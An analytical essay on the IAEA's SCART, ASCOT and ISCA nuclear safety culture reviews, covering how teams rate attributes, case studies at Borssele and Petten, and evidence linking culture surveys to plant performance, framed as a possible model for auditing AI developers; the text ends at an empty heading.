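# The IAEA's safety culture reviews (SCART) as a model for auditing AI developers

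## What is a SCART review, and where does it come from?

A Safety Culture Assessment Review Team, or SCART, was a group of outside experts whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent to a nuclear organisation to judge whether the people running it put safety first in practice. Each mission lasted about two weeks and took place only at the request of the plant or its government. The team looked at behaviour and attitudes at every level, from the board of directors to the shop floor. Other IAEA reviews covered the reactor's design and technical operation. The host plant then received a report with recommendations, which the IAEA could not enforce. The IAEA has since replaced SCART with a similar service, the Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA).

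Under the IAEA's *SCART Guidelines* (2008), agency staff visited the plant 6 to 12 months before a mission to explain the method, agree dates and settle the finances. The sample timetable for the mission covers 14 days. The team trains over the opening weekend, and Monday is for presentations and a tour. The team then spends most of its time on interviews and observation, before drafting a preliminary report on the second Thursday and presenting it to the plant on Friday. Regulators and design organisations could also request a mission. Whoever made the request, the IAEA advised keeping to one facility as far as possible, because it thought that reviewing a whole operating company, especially one that ran every nuclear site in a country, could be impractical and lower the quality of the work.

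### Advice without the power to compel

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with 180 member states, according to its annual report for 2024. It is best known for safeguards, its inspections to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. States are bound by treaty to accept those inspections, but not the agency's safety reviews. The IAEA writes safety standards and advises on how to apply them, while each state licenses and regulates its own plants. *Supporting Member States*, an IAEA brochure from about 2022, lists 17 review and advisory services in safety and security, all offered only at a state's request.

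Most of the 17 are peer reviews. The IAEA defines a peer review as a documented review against IAEA standards and guidance by peers who are independent of the work. A peer must have at least the expertise that the original work required. To count as independent, the peer must have had no part in that work and, "to the extent practical", enough freedom from funding considerations to be impartial. The qualification is needed because the state that requests a review normally pays for it. SCART had some protection against a panel friendly to the host, because an IAEA staff member led the team and chose its members. Nobody from the host country could serve on the team, although the host could propose reviewers from elsewhere.

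A SCART review differs from a regulatory inspection, in which inspectors act under national law, look for breaches of it, and can order the operator to correct them. It also differs from a certification audit, which compares an organisation with a fixed code and ends in a verdict that others can rely on. The IAEA disclaims both roles in its brochure, along with licensing and the certification of designs.

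SCART teams compared what they found with the IAEA's safety standards, and where a plant fell short they normally recommended a remedy. But no plant passed or failed, and no penalty followed. The IAEA also runs a broader review of how a nuclear plant is run, called OSART. In the foreword to the *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to EPZ*, the company that operates the Borssele plant in the Netherlands, the Director General writes that acting on the advice is "entirely discretionary". The IAEA also begins each OSART review expecting the plant to meet its country's safety requirements already. A team that starts with that expectation is badly placed to catch an operator that is hiding something, and the IAEA does not claim otherwise.

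SCART reviews were voluntary, but they had slightly more force than that word suggests, because the IAEA sent the final report to the national regulator as well as to the plant. The regulator could then use its own powers to follow up on the findings. The state decided whether to release the report more widely. A plant that asked for a SCART mission therefore took some risk with its regulator but very little with the public.

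### What "safety culture" means

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, examined what had gone wrong and developed the concept of safety culture. *The Mindset of Nuclear Safety* (Verlini, 2008) is an interview in the IAEA's own magazine with two people who worked on SCART: Anne Kerhoas, a safety specialist at the agency, and Marin Ignatov, the officer responsible for the SCART guidelines. Kerhoas said that the nuclear community had long paid close attention to engineering, but had come to see organisation and culture as vital only in the previous two decades or so.

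In 1991, INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes safety at a nuclear plant an overriding priority and gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA reprinted the definition in its *ASCOT Guidelines* (1994), the handbook for an earlier review service. Under this definition, a burnt-out bulb in a corridor does not warrant a shutdown, but a doubtful valve in the cooling system may, and the production schedule must not decide whether the plant shuts down.

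INSAG saw two components of safety culture. The first is the framework within which people work, which management is responsible for building. The second is how staff at all levels respond to that framework, since a company can write an excellent manual that its night shift ignores. INSAG did not think it was enough for staff to follow the manual without thinking. It wanted them to carry out safety duties with alertness, knowledge and a sense of accountability.

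INSAG argued that attitudes are intangible but have tangible results, which reviewers can use to test the attitudes behind them. Every IAEA safety culture review depends on that claim. In the 1990s, reviewers following the ASCOT handbook toured the plant looking for leaks, poor lighting and rubbish, checked whether people wore hard hats and film badges, and noted how watchful the control room staff seemed. The IAEA reasoned that a badly kept plant probably had weaknesses in its safety culture as well. That inference is plausible, but a tidy plant is weaker evidence of a good safety culture, because staff can clean up before a visit. The agency relied mainly on interviews for its conclusions, and it conceded that even thorough checks of equipment, documents and procedures would not necessarily reveal how strong a safety culture was.

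Ignatov also said that a culture is strong only where people follow the rules because they understand the hazard and share the norms behind them, not because they fear sanctions. If he is right, there is a good case for keeping these reviews away from anyone who can punish, because staff facing a possible penalty will appear to comply whatever they believe. He was less prescient about the state of the industry, telling Verlini that poor safety cultures were rare in it. Less than three years later, the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan occurred. A weak safety culture contributed significantly to it, according to the investigations that the agency now cites on its web page for ISCA.

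### From ASCOT to SCART to ISCA

The IAEA has run three services of this kind. ASCOT, short for Assessment of Safety Culture in Organizations Team, was the smallest. Three experts came for a week and spoke to staff at the government regulator, the company's headquarters and the plant. A state could instead have one ASCOT expert join another IAEA review, or have two experts give a two-day workshop so that its organisations could assess themselves. The IAEA ruled out scores of any kind, reasoning that the aim was to find things to improve and that comparing plants would not help.

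SCART replaced ASCOT, and the IAEA published its guidelines in July 2008. In the foreword, the agency quoted its Director General, who had told a 2002 meeting of the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that laws and regulators were not enough without a safety culture to give effect to them. SCART doubled the time on site, required at least two behavioural scientists on the team, and had reviewers rate 37 specific statements about the organisation, grouped under five broad characteristics. Its scope was narrower, because a SCART team concentrated on the plant and the corporate activities that directly affected it, whereas ASCOT reviewers also examined how the regulator and headquarters influenced the plant.

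ISCA began as a companion to OSART. EPZ asked for a safety culture assessment to run alongside the OSART mission to Borssele in September 2014, and describes the result as the first combined OSART/ISCA mission. In 2016 the IAEA published its *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines*, and it has marked the pages of the SCART guidelines as superseded by that publication. The IAEA's 2022 brochure lists ISCA as a separate service and no longer lists SCART.

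| | ASCOT | SCART | ISCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 1994 | 2008 | 2016 |
| Time on site | one week | about two weeks | two to three weeks |
| Team | three experts | leader, deputy and four to six reviewers | at least two safety culture experts |
| Main subject | regulator, headquarters and plant | preferably a single facility | organisation holding a nuclear licence |

Anyone who wants such a review in 2026 would therefore ask for an ISCA. According to the IAEA's page *Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA)*, licence holders can request one at any stage from design to decommissioning, and a follow-up visit typically comes 18 to 24 months later. Regulators could request a SCART mission, but the page does not invite them to request an ISCA. They can use a separate advisory service, the Safety Culture Continuous Improvement Process, in which the IAEA runs workshops and teaches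 organisations to assess themselves. Ordinary OSART missions also address safety culture, and the IAEA (2021) reports in its OSART brochure that it strengthened the focus on the subject after Fukushima.

The criteria have also been changing. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, nuclear organisations had trouble complying with several sets of guidelines that meant much the same thing but were structured differently. In 2016 the IAEA started to reconcile its own framework with those of industry bodies and of government institutions in Finland, Japan and the United States. It has published the result, the Harmonised Safety Culture Model, and plans to add it to ISCA as additional criteria. The agency's ISCA page still describes the model as under development.

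### How many missions took place

The total number of SCART missions is unclear. The only one that can be named with confidence is the 2008 review of Santa María de Garoña, a nuclear power plant in Spain. Kerhoas told Verlini in September of that year that "missions" had allowed the agency to validate the main principles of the method, so there were others. But neither the interview nor the guidelines contain a list, and the IAEA's later figure of more than 1,200 reviews and advisory missions covers all its services. The agency keeps an online calendar of planned and completed reviews, with reports or summaries "as appropriate", and it may be possible to count the SCART missions from that.

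The IAEA numbers its OSART missions, and the one to Borssele was the 178th since the programme began in 1982. By contrast, outsiders have confirmation of only one plant that received a SCART review, and must otherwise rely on the word of the people who ran the service. Kerhoas called SCART a sensitive tool that could reveal early signs of a deteriorating safety culture. She may well have been right, but she gave no example, and the reports that might contain one belong to the states that received them.

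### What SCART was for, and what it left out

The IAEA set six objectives for SCART. Three were to give the host a valid assessment of its safety culture against international standards, a method for finding strengths and weaknesses, and recommendations where its performance fell short of international practice. The other three concerned learning: key plant staff would discuss their experience with specialists, the visiting reviewers and observers would broaden their own experience, and all member states would hear about good practices the team had found. A mission was partly a training exercise for the visitors, which helps to explain why observers from other countries joined and took part in interviews.

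The IAEA also ruled out using SCART to rank plants against one another. It kept the team's numerical ratings out of the mission report in case anyone used them for benchmarking, and it advised against combining them into a single safety culture index, even within the team. SCART also did not attribute good or bad results to individuals. Interviews were the main source of evidence, and the agency considered confidentiality essential to them. A shift supervisor who expects to see a colleague named in the report has good reason to say little. Finally, a mission did not replace a full review of the management system, which is the formal set of policies, processes and responsibilities by which the plant is run.

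These exclusions made it easier for a plant to invite the team in and for its staff to speak freely, but they also meant that a regulator, investor or neighbour who did obtain a SCART report could not use it to tell whether one plant was safer than another.

People concerned with AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have looked to such reviews for evidence that model tests don't provide. Tests can show how a model behaves under test conditions, but not what the company does when a safety concern conflicts with a release date. SCART reviewers had to answer the nuclear version of that question. They judged whether safety was a primary consideration when managers allocated resources, whether staff were convinced that safety and production went hand in hand, and how much time pressure staff worked under.

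## How does a review team reach its findings?

SCART reviewers rated 37 statements, which the IAEA called "attributes". Each describes how people act or think in an organisation with a strong safety culture. The agency took them from a safety guide it published in 2006. The table gives a few shortened attributes from each of the five characteristics, with a question a reviewer might ask.

| Characteristic | Attributes | Examples | Sample question |
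|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety is a clearly recognised value | 6 | The business plan reflects the importance of safety; colleagues support safety-conscious behaviour | What happens if somebody takes shortcuts when the unit is behind schedule? |
| B. Leadership for safety is clear | 10 | Senior managers are committed to safety; managers consider safety when they reorganise; staff and managers trust each other | How did senior managers back their supervisors the last time they stopped operations for safety reasons? |
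| C. Accountability for safety is clear | 5 | People understand their roles; they comply with regulations and procedures | What would happen to a worker who ignored a procedure to meet a production target? |
| D. Safety is integrated into all activities | 9 | Procedures are good; time pressure and workload are reasonable; departments cooperate | What would an operator do on reaching a step in a procedure that looks like a mistake? |
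| E. Safety is learning driven | 7 | People at all levels have a questioning attitude; managers encourage open reporting of deviations and errors | Which problems have staff reported that managers then fixed? |

The SCART guidelines contain 22 pages of questions that reviewers could use as prompts. Many ask for an example. It is harder to make up an occasion when a manager delayed a start-up for safety than to say that safety comes first, especially if the reviewer is going to interview colleagues who would have been there. Some of the questions are weaker, such as one about how free-time activities help to resolve conflicts between people.

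### Preparation

On their preparatory visit, IAEA staff also walked round the site and helped the host decide whether to survey its employees. The host wrote and ran any survey itself, and could ask the agency for advice. The team needed the results at least a month before the mission.

A survey could reach far more people than the reviewers could interview, and the IAEA considered it the only method that might guarantee anonymity. The agency also warned that employees may give the answers they think management wants to hear. That seems more likely when management runs the survey.

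About two months before the mission, the host sent the team its organisation charts, business plan, safety policies and the results of any earlier safety culture assessments.

Kerhoas told Verlini that a team usually had five reviewers besides its leader and deputy, and that a credible result required a balance of behavioural scientists and technical specialists. An engineer can tell whether a backlog of repairs is dangerous, while a psychologist is better able to notice when three people have given the same rehearsed answer. Before starting work, the reviewers trained together at the plant for at least two days, practising interviews, note-taking and rating attributes.

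### Interviews and observation

Interviews were confidential and lasted up to an hour. Reviewers had themes to cover but no fixed script, so they could pursue an unexpected answer. The IAEA told them to start by winning the interviewee's trust, to avoid leading questions, and to keep the conversation from becoming an interrogation. They noted the answers, any examples, and the atmosphere in the room.

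In the IAEA's sample timetable, four reviewers carry out 88 interviews and 16 observations over seven working days. Eight of the interviews are with senior managers. Of the other 80, half are with people in operations and maintenance, which is the minimum the agency recommended. Only ten are with shop-floor workers.

The example timetable is weakest on the Monday of the second week, when the team assesses characteristic D, which includes time pressure and workload. Ten of that day's twelve interviewees are middle managers and the other two are first-line supervisors, so a team that copied the timetable would hear about workload that day only from people who supervise others. The IAEA advised interviewing every level from middle management to the shop floor for each characteristic. Reviewers could, however, draw on what shop-floor workers had told them the week before.

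Reviewers also watched people at work, usually for no more than an hour at a time. They sat in on shift changeovers, pre-job briefings, simulator training and management meetings, and wrote up their notes by that evening. They had read most of the documents in advance, and checked them again on site when interviews seemed to contradict them or each other.

The reviewers interviewed senior managers last, on the second Wednesday, and could by then ask them about what the plant's other staff had said.

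### From ratings to findings

Each afternoon the reviewers met and reported only what they had heard and seen that day. The IAEA did not want them to exchange opinions yet, because a senior or forceful reviewer might sway the others. Each reviewer then worked alone, writing a comment on every attribute of the characteristic under review and rating each one from 1 to 9. A higher number meant stronger evidence that the attribute was present.

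The team leader collected the ratings and took the median, the middle value when the ratings are put in order. The next morning the team saw the individual ratings and the median, and each reviewer explained their reasoning. The team then discussed the attribute until it reached a common view.

A median of 1 to 3 marked an area for improvement and usually led to a recommendation. A median of 4 to 6 might lead to a suggestion, which was advice on how to improve where the team had found no obvious weakness. A median of 7 to 9 marked a strength. If a strength was novel, had a proven benefit and could work elsewhere, the team could also call it a good practice for other plants to copy.

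Suppose five reviewers rate the attribute on open reporting of deviations and errors at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7. The median is 3, so the attribute is an area for improvement. The mean is 3.8, close to the middle band, because the 7 pulls it up. If the 7 were a 9, the mean would rise to 4.2 but the median would still be 3. The IAEA preferred the median because ratings in a small group are often lopsided and every reviewer should count equally.

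However, a team that looked only at the median could miss an important story that only one dissenting reviewer had heard. The IAEA therefore told teams to examine any attribute on which two reviewers' scores differed by 4 points or more, which includes the example, where the gap is 5.

Suppose the reviewer who gave a 7 had interviewed engineers, who described reporting several faults that managers then fixed. The other four had spoken mostly to maintenance workers, who said a colleague had lost a promotion after admitting a mistake. The discussion might reveal a simple misunderstanding, such as a reviewer having misread the attribute. But if both accounts are true, the team has learned that reporting errors at this plant is safe for engineers and risky for maintenance workers, which is more useful to the host than a 3 or a 7.

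If the reviewers still disagree, they put the attribute aside until they have interviewed senior managers, and may gather more evidence. The team leader decides how to resolve any remaining disagreement. The sample timetable would leave little time for this, because the team discusses error reporting on the morning of the senior managers' interviews and drafts its report the next day.

Once the team agrees that reporting needs to improve, it writes a recommendation. The IAEA wanted recommendations to be realistic and to deal with the underlying problem. Telling staff to report more errors would only address the symptom, so the team might instead advise the plant to keep error reports out of promotion decisions.

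The ratings rest on little evidence. On the Thursday of the first week, each reviewer conducts four interviews and then has to rate all ten leadership attributes that evening, with help from what colleagues reported in the afternoon. The difference between a 4 and a 5 therefore means little. With an even number of reviewers, the median can also be 3.5 or 6.5, which falls between the bands. These problems do little harm if the ratings are only used to start a discussion, but they would matter far more if a licence or a fine depended on them.

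### Why there is no overall score

The IAEA advised against an overall index because the attributes are not equally important and some may depend on others.

A simple average of all 37 attributes would give leadership, which has ten, twice the weight of accountability, which has five, merely because its list is longer. Trust between managers and staff is a leadership attribute, and trust throughout the organisation is an attribute under characteristic D. All four suggested questions about the first appear again under the second, so a plant with a trust problem would lose marks twice. An average could also hide a serious failing. A plant with excellent procedures, training and housekeeping could get a respectable score even if its staff were afraid to report errors.

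The IAEA wanted to prevent comparisons between plants by keeping the medians out of the report. Such comparisons would have been unsound anyway, because the agency advised teams to adapt the descriptions of high and low ratings to each plant, taking the national culture into account, so a 3 in Spain might not mean the same as a 3 in Japan.

### The host's employee in the meetings

The host appointed a senior employee, the "host facility peer", who attended every meeting of the review team but did not rate the attributes. According to the IAEA, the peer's role was to tell the team leader which of the plant's staff could explain something the team had misunderstood or needed clarified. Visitors with two weeks to understand a nuclear plant need such a person, because they can easily mistake an unusual local procedure for negligence.

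But the arrangement weakens the promise of confidentiality. The peer arranged for staff to be available for interview and was in the room each afternoon when reviewers reported what interviewees had told them. Even if the reviewers left out names, the peer could often have worked out who had said what. The sample timetable never has more than one maintenance worker from the shop floor on any day, so if a reviewer reported that a maintenance worker was afraid to raise concerns, there would have been few people it could be.

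The peer was also present in the mornings, when the leader presented the ratings that the IAEA wanted to keep within the team. A well-chosen peer would no doubt have been discreet, but a worker deciding whether to speak frankly would have had to trust that. The team could have met alone, called on the peer when it had a question, and still had most of the benefit of the peer's help.

### The report and the follow-up

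The preliminary report contained strengths, areas for improvement, recommendations, suggestions and good practices. The plant's managers decided whether to invite journalists to the meeting where the team presented it. The team leader then finished the report in Vienna, and the managers had another chance to comment, but at that stage the IAEA allowed only editorial changes to the recommendations, suggestions and good practices.

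A follow-up visit could take place 12 to 18 months after the mission, with a team made up of the leader, the deputy and one reviewer. They mainly checked what the plant had done about the advice, including whether staff could read the findings, whether the plant had built the recommendations into an improvement programme, and whether there were signs of progress at every level. A host that wanted a full reassessment had to wait at least three years after the original mission, because the IAEA believed that cultures change slowly.

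### What ISCA changed

SCART reviewers looked for evidence on 37 attributes from the first interview onward. Working from a list may lead reviewers to fit problems into its categories. If a plant's real problem is a feud between two departments that goes back to a merger, for example, they may record it as a low rating for teamwork and not investigate further.

ISCA teams work in the opposite order, first describing the culture as they find it and only then comparing it with the IAEA's standards. In the Borssele report, the IAEA says that keeping these stages separate is critical, because otherwise the assessment becomes a checklist audit.

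For the descriptive stage, the Borssele team used a model by the American organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, which divides culture into three levels. Artefacts are the signs and behaviour that a visitor can observe. Values are what the organisation says it cares about, such as "safety first". Basic assumptions are beliefs so familiar that people rarely notice or state them. The IAEA compares the model to an iceberg, with only the artefacts above the water.

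In a hypothetical case, a visitor notices that a plant's staff file very few error reports, even though welcoming them is one of the plant's stated values. The reason may be an unwritten assumption, such as that competent people don't make mistakes. If so, redesigning the reporting form probably won't lead staff to file more reports.

The Borssele team drew on documents, a questionnaire, interviews, observation, focus groups (guided discussions with several employees at once) and the OSART team's daily findings. ISCA teams analyse each source separately, so that a striking interview does not influence how they read the questionnaire, and then look for themes that appear across the sources. According to the IAEA's web page *ISCA review mission*, this produces an "image" of the culture, which the team compares with the five characteristics and the agency's safety standards.

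The IAEA's guide *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) uses the same two stages and shows the descriptive one in more detail. In one example, assessors hold three focus groups with staff from different departments and levels. They notice that people from different levels are guarded with each other, that planners and maintenance supervisors are at odds, and that younger staff say little. From these and similar observations they conclude that the plant has distinct subcultures, that its departments struggle to coordinate, and that it pays little attention to mentoring. They judge whether any of this is good or bad for safety only later, when they turn to the IAEA's five characteristics.

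The questionnaire also became more important. SCART hosts could choose to run their own survey, but the Borssele team gave the IAEA's questionnaire to all employees. This meant that the host no longer controlled the wording and the team could compare departments and levels of seniority. The IAEA warns that a response rate below 70 per cent can make the results less valid, and Kerhoas told Verlini that surveys may capture only the visible level of a culture.

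The IAEA seems to have dropped SCART's nine-point ratings. Its description of the method at Borssele has no rating step. In its 2016 self-assessment guide, only the questionnaire produces figures, and the IAEA tells assessors not to turn findings from interviews, observation or focus groups into numbers because this would destroy their value.

This makes the method better at finding the unexpected, but it makes disagreement harder to detect. SCART's ratings showed a team exactly where its members disagreed, and the 4-point rule required them to deal with it, whereas an ISCA team has to notice disagreement in discussion. The IAEA acknowledges that the results of this kind of study are always open to the interpreter's bias, and it relies on a diverse and reflective team to limit the problem. Two competent teams could describe the same plant differently, and an outsider would have no ratings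 to compare.

ISCA teams also involve senior managers earlier. At Borssele the assessment included three workshops with them, intended to build a shared understanding of the findings. Managers who help interpret a finding are probably more likely to act on it. But they also have more chances to talk the team out of it than under SCART, where reviewers normally interviewed them last.

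## Do safety culture reviews make nuclear plants safer?

Nobody has shown that a safety culture review makes a nuclear plant less likely to have an accident. There is reasonable evidence that plants with better scores on staff surveys of safety culture also run somewhat better. In one well-documented case, the Borssele plant in the Netherlands changed a great deal after an IAEA team criticised its culture. But no published study appears to compare reviewed plants with similar unreviewed ones, and there is hardly any evidence on whether two teams would reach the same view of the same plant.

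### Would two teams agree?

The obvious test would be to have two teams review the same plant independently and then compare their reports. The IAEA does not seem to have published such a trial for SCART or ISCA.

The company NRG runs a research reactor, a medical isotope plant and a waste facility at Petten, in the Netherlands. World Nuclear News' *Strong safety culture at Petten reactor* (2016) reported that an IAEA team reviewed the reactor's safety in October 2016 and concluded that NRG had developed a strong safety culture. Eight months later, another team arrived to assess safety culture and listed eight areas that needed attention. The IAEA's *Report of the Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA)* noted that staff described some senior managers as "distant and non-communicative", and that 169 of the isotope plant's 372 management documents were overdue for revision.

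The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The first team looked at the reactor, where the ISCA team also found approachable managers and had few complaints about the documents. Much of the ISCA team's criticism concerned the isotope plant and NRG's senior management. The teams also weren't independent, because one of the three ISCA reviewers had been on the 2016 team. The Petten reviews are therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers agree, but they show how much a verdict depends on which parts of an organization are reviewed.

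### Do culture scores track performance?

The best evidence comes from the United States. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating. Two of the researchers worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owns the survey data.

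In the summer of 2010, workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the answers to 60 of the statements for each site and compared the result with 11 measures of the site's performance in 2010 and in 2011. The table shows eight of the 11. A negative correlation means sites with better culture scores had fewer problems. Statistically significant results are in bold.

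| Performance measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | **−0.36** |
| Inspection findings linked to culture | **−0.39** | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | **−0.30** |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | **−0.27** | **−0.45** |
| Rate of human error | **−0.36** | −0.22 |
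| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | **−0.31** |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures, six correlations were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011, far more than chance would likely produce. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring them shows that culture scores are associated with between 7 and 20 per cent of the variation between sites. A regulator could use the scores to decide which sites to examine more closely, but not to determine whether a particular plant was safe.

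The 2010 correlations could also exist because workers rate their plant's culture lower after a bad year. The 2011 figures are better evidence, but a plant that did badly in 2010 probably had some of the same problems a year later, and Morrow and colleagues did not adjust for that. Some of the performance measures also depended on opinions about culture, because NRC inspectors judged which of their findings had a cultural cause. The results for shutdowns and chemistry are more convincing because those measures depend much less on anyone's opinion of the plant, and both had significant correlations with culture in both years.

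Workers' responses to statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7 and were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Their responses to questions about managers and colleagues were more informative.

Research in other industries also links stronger safety culture to better safety, though not consistently. Morrow and colleagues cite reviews of earlier studies that found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between culture survey scores and accidents or injuries. But in one five-year study of workers, the safety climate of their groups did not predict accident rates the following year. According to an older literature review on the NRC's website, evidence of a link between culture and safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

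Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) later commissioned its own survey from the University of Manchester, and reissued the guide to it in July 2026. In *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, Siegl, Clarke and colleagues tested the survey in 2023 on 3,480 workers at 15 of the country's 17 licensed nuclear organisations. They considered comparing the results with the organisations' safety records, but found no figures that were comparable across sites. Accidents were too rare, and counts of lesser incidents depended partly on how readily staff reported them, so an organisation that reported honestly could look worse than one that hid its mistakes.

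The researchers instead asked 67 ONR inspectors to rate the organisations' safety performance. Organisations the inspectors rated highly scored better on all six parts of the survey than those they rated poorly. When the researchers split the organisations into three groups, the survey separated the worst from the rest, but it distinguished the best from the middling on only three parts: senior leadership, accountability and reporting. This suggests that the survey is better at finding weak organisations than at ranking good ones. But the inspectors may have been reacting to the same signs of a good or bad culture as the workers, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence about safety.

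Siegl and colleagues also write that earlier attempts to base a survey on the IAEA's Harmonised Safety Culture Model had problems with validity and reliability. That matters because the IAEA plans to add the model to ISCA's criteria.

All of this evidence concerns surveys, not SCART missions. SCART ratings are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether they predicted anything, and Kerhoas gave no data for her claim that SCART could reveal early deterioration. ISCA teams do use a questionnaire, but surveys can suffer from low response rates and reporting errors. At Petten about 60 per cent of staff responded, short of the 70 per cent that the IAEA advises. The IAEA team also found errors in an outside firm's summary of NRG's safety culture survey. NRG had missed them because it did not have the underlying data.

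### What happened at Borssele

Even a perfect measure of safety culture would not show that a review can improve it. The fullest account of a plant before and after a review comes from Borssele, where two safety culture specialists joined the OSART mission of September 2014. The IAEA team concluded that staff shared the unspoken assumption "We are safe". People who take safety for granted see little reason to question sloppy or inconsistent work, which then comes to seem acceptable. The team thought this would keep the plant from improving until people began to ask, "Are we safe?"

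The evidence for this was mostly about managers. In the staff survey, 46 per cent of answers about whether managers were visible in the field were negative. The plant had had four managers since 2010, and staff asked which reorganisation was meant when one was mentioned. People at the plant felt that nobody should raise a problem without also bringing a solution, and the team feared this would filter out bad news. Before introducing one new procedure, the plant had written another for dealing with people who ignored it.

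The team made four recommendations on safety culture. It wanted EPZ, the plant's operator, to:

- communicate better, so that all staff understood the importance of nuclear safety;
- learn from experience through an effective process;
- consider safety whenever it reorganised;
- establish leadership that clearly expressed the value of safety.

EPZ changed how it managed the plant over the next three years. In 2014 the chief executive, who held the operating licence, had no direct contact with nuclear operations, and one manager was responsible for operations and another for nuclear safety. EPZ gave both responsibilities to one plant manager and merged the corporate and plant management teams. A new chief executive, appointed in October 2015, moved his office to the plant. The company assessed its nine senior managers and replaced four of them. It required managers to spend more time in the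 field and held sessions in which employees from different departments and levels discussed how their work affected nuclear safety.

The most persuasive example comes from the 2016 outage, when the reactor was shut down for maintenance and two check valves in the primary system showed deviations. EPZ could have made a quick repair, but it brought forward a modification planned for 2017, knowing that this would lengthen the outage, which cost money. This is EPZ's own account, but it describes the kind of choice that safety culture is supposed to affect.

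The IAEA checked the technical recommendations in December 2016 and the cultural ones in November 2017, more than three years after the mission. It judged all four safety culture recommendations resolved. Staff in focus groups told the reviewers that communication and leadership had improved. Two indicators had improved as well:

- Workers had exceeded the daily radiation dose limit 28 times in 2016, but did so only twice during the 2017 outage.
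- The share of lessons from significant events, mostly at other plants, that Borssele had implemented satisfactorily rose from 50 to 80 per cent.

The detailed 2017 findings come from a scanned copy of the IAEA report on a private website, but the Dutch government confirmed the overall result. In *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (2017), the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management told parliament that EPZ had completed all 22 of the mission's recommendations and that the IAEA team was particularly pleased with the progress on leadership and safety culture.

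### How much credit does the review deserve?

The review probably influenced what EPZ's managers did. They adopted the team's question, "Are we safe?", as the aim of their own programme, and much of what they changed responded to specific criticisms. It is harder to say whether the plant became safer, and harder still to say how much the review contributed to any improvement.

In the 2014 staff survey, 46 per cent of answers about managers' presence were negative. A 2017 figure would have allowed a direct comparison, but EPZ was still repeating the survey when the IAEA closed the recommendation on leadership, so the reviewers relied on focus groups and on what the company had done.

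The fall in dose breaches is also less impressive than it looks. The baseline is 2016, two years after the mission, and there is no figure for 2014. The amount and type of radioactive work may also have differed between the two periods. In December 2016, the IAEA decided that the plant had resolved the recommendation about workers and managers taking responsibility for radiation protection, even though the 28 breaches occurred that year. When another OSART team visited in 2023, it asked the plant to strengthen its radiation protection again, including dose planning, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA conducts safety review at Borssele*. The new team may have looked at different things, so this doesn't prove that the gains had disappeared, but it is a reason not to treat "resolved" as permanent.

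Too much else was changing at Borssele to isolate the effect of the review. A new chief executive who focused on safety might have made many of the same changes anyway. EPZ was also carrying out the safety measures required after Fukushima, dealing with the results of its ten-yearly safety review, and getting help from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body. The coal-fired plant on the same site closed, which left management with only the nuclear plant to run.

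A comparison with similar plants over the same years would help separate these influences. The Borssele Benchmark Committee's *Safety Benchmark of Borssele, Nuclear Power Plant* (2018) compared the plant with other reactors, but it used OSART findings to evaluate operational safety, so it is not an independent check on those findings.

Finally, the IAEA was judging the response to its own advice. The 2017 safety culture reviewers were not the two who had made the recommendations, which helps a little, but the agency still had an interest in finding that its missions work.

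An IAEA follow-up review can find that problems remain. When two reviewers returned to Petten in April 2019, they judged that none of the five recommendations from the Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) was fully resolved. Three had made satisfactory progress, one had made insufficient progress and one received a mixed verdict. The IAEA's *Report of the Follow-up Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA)* (2019) criticised NRG for, among other things, doing too little to understand and reduce the workload that staff complained of.

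The same report shows that "satisfactory" can be a generous rating, given for effort and plans when there are hardly any results to judge. NRG's scheme to get senior managers out into the field had only just started, and its first leadership course was still running. The reviewers were satisfied because the procedures were in place.

A literature review for the NRC by PNNL, an American national laboratory, called for more attention to how organisations create, maintain and strengthen their safety cultures. Some steps taken at Borssele and Petten, such as replacing managers and giving one person clear responsibility, are plausible ways to do this, but two cases without a comparison are not enough to show which steps work.

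### Did outside reviewers miss Davis-Besse and Fukushima?

Safety culture reviews should also be judged by the disasters they fail to predict. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor vessel's steel lid. Siegl and colleagues list Davis-Besse with Chernobyl and Fukushima among the cases in which investigators found failings in safety culture. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) supports that view of Fukushima.

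These investigators knew what had gone wrong before they started. After an accident, an investigator can easily find managers who ignored a warning, and might find similar managers at plants that never have an accident. The investigations are good evidence that culture matters, but they do not show that a visiting team would have recognised the danger in time.

Neither case directly tests SCART. The service did not exist when workers found the damage at Davis-Besse, where the main outside scrutiny came from the NRC's inspectors and the industry's own evaluators. There is also no public record of a SCART mission to Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA had sent an OSART team to another plant run by the same company, TEPCO, in 2004 and had reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007, but neither was a safety culture review of Fukushima Daiichi. A systematic comparison of outside reviewers' findings with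 what later happened at the plants would be much more useful than another account of why culture matters. It would have to include plants where nothing went wrong.

### Which reviews does the public see?

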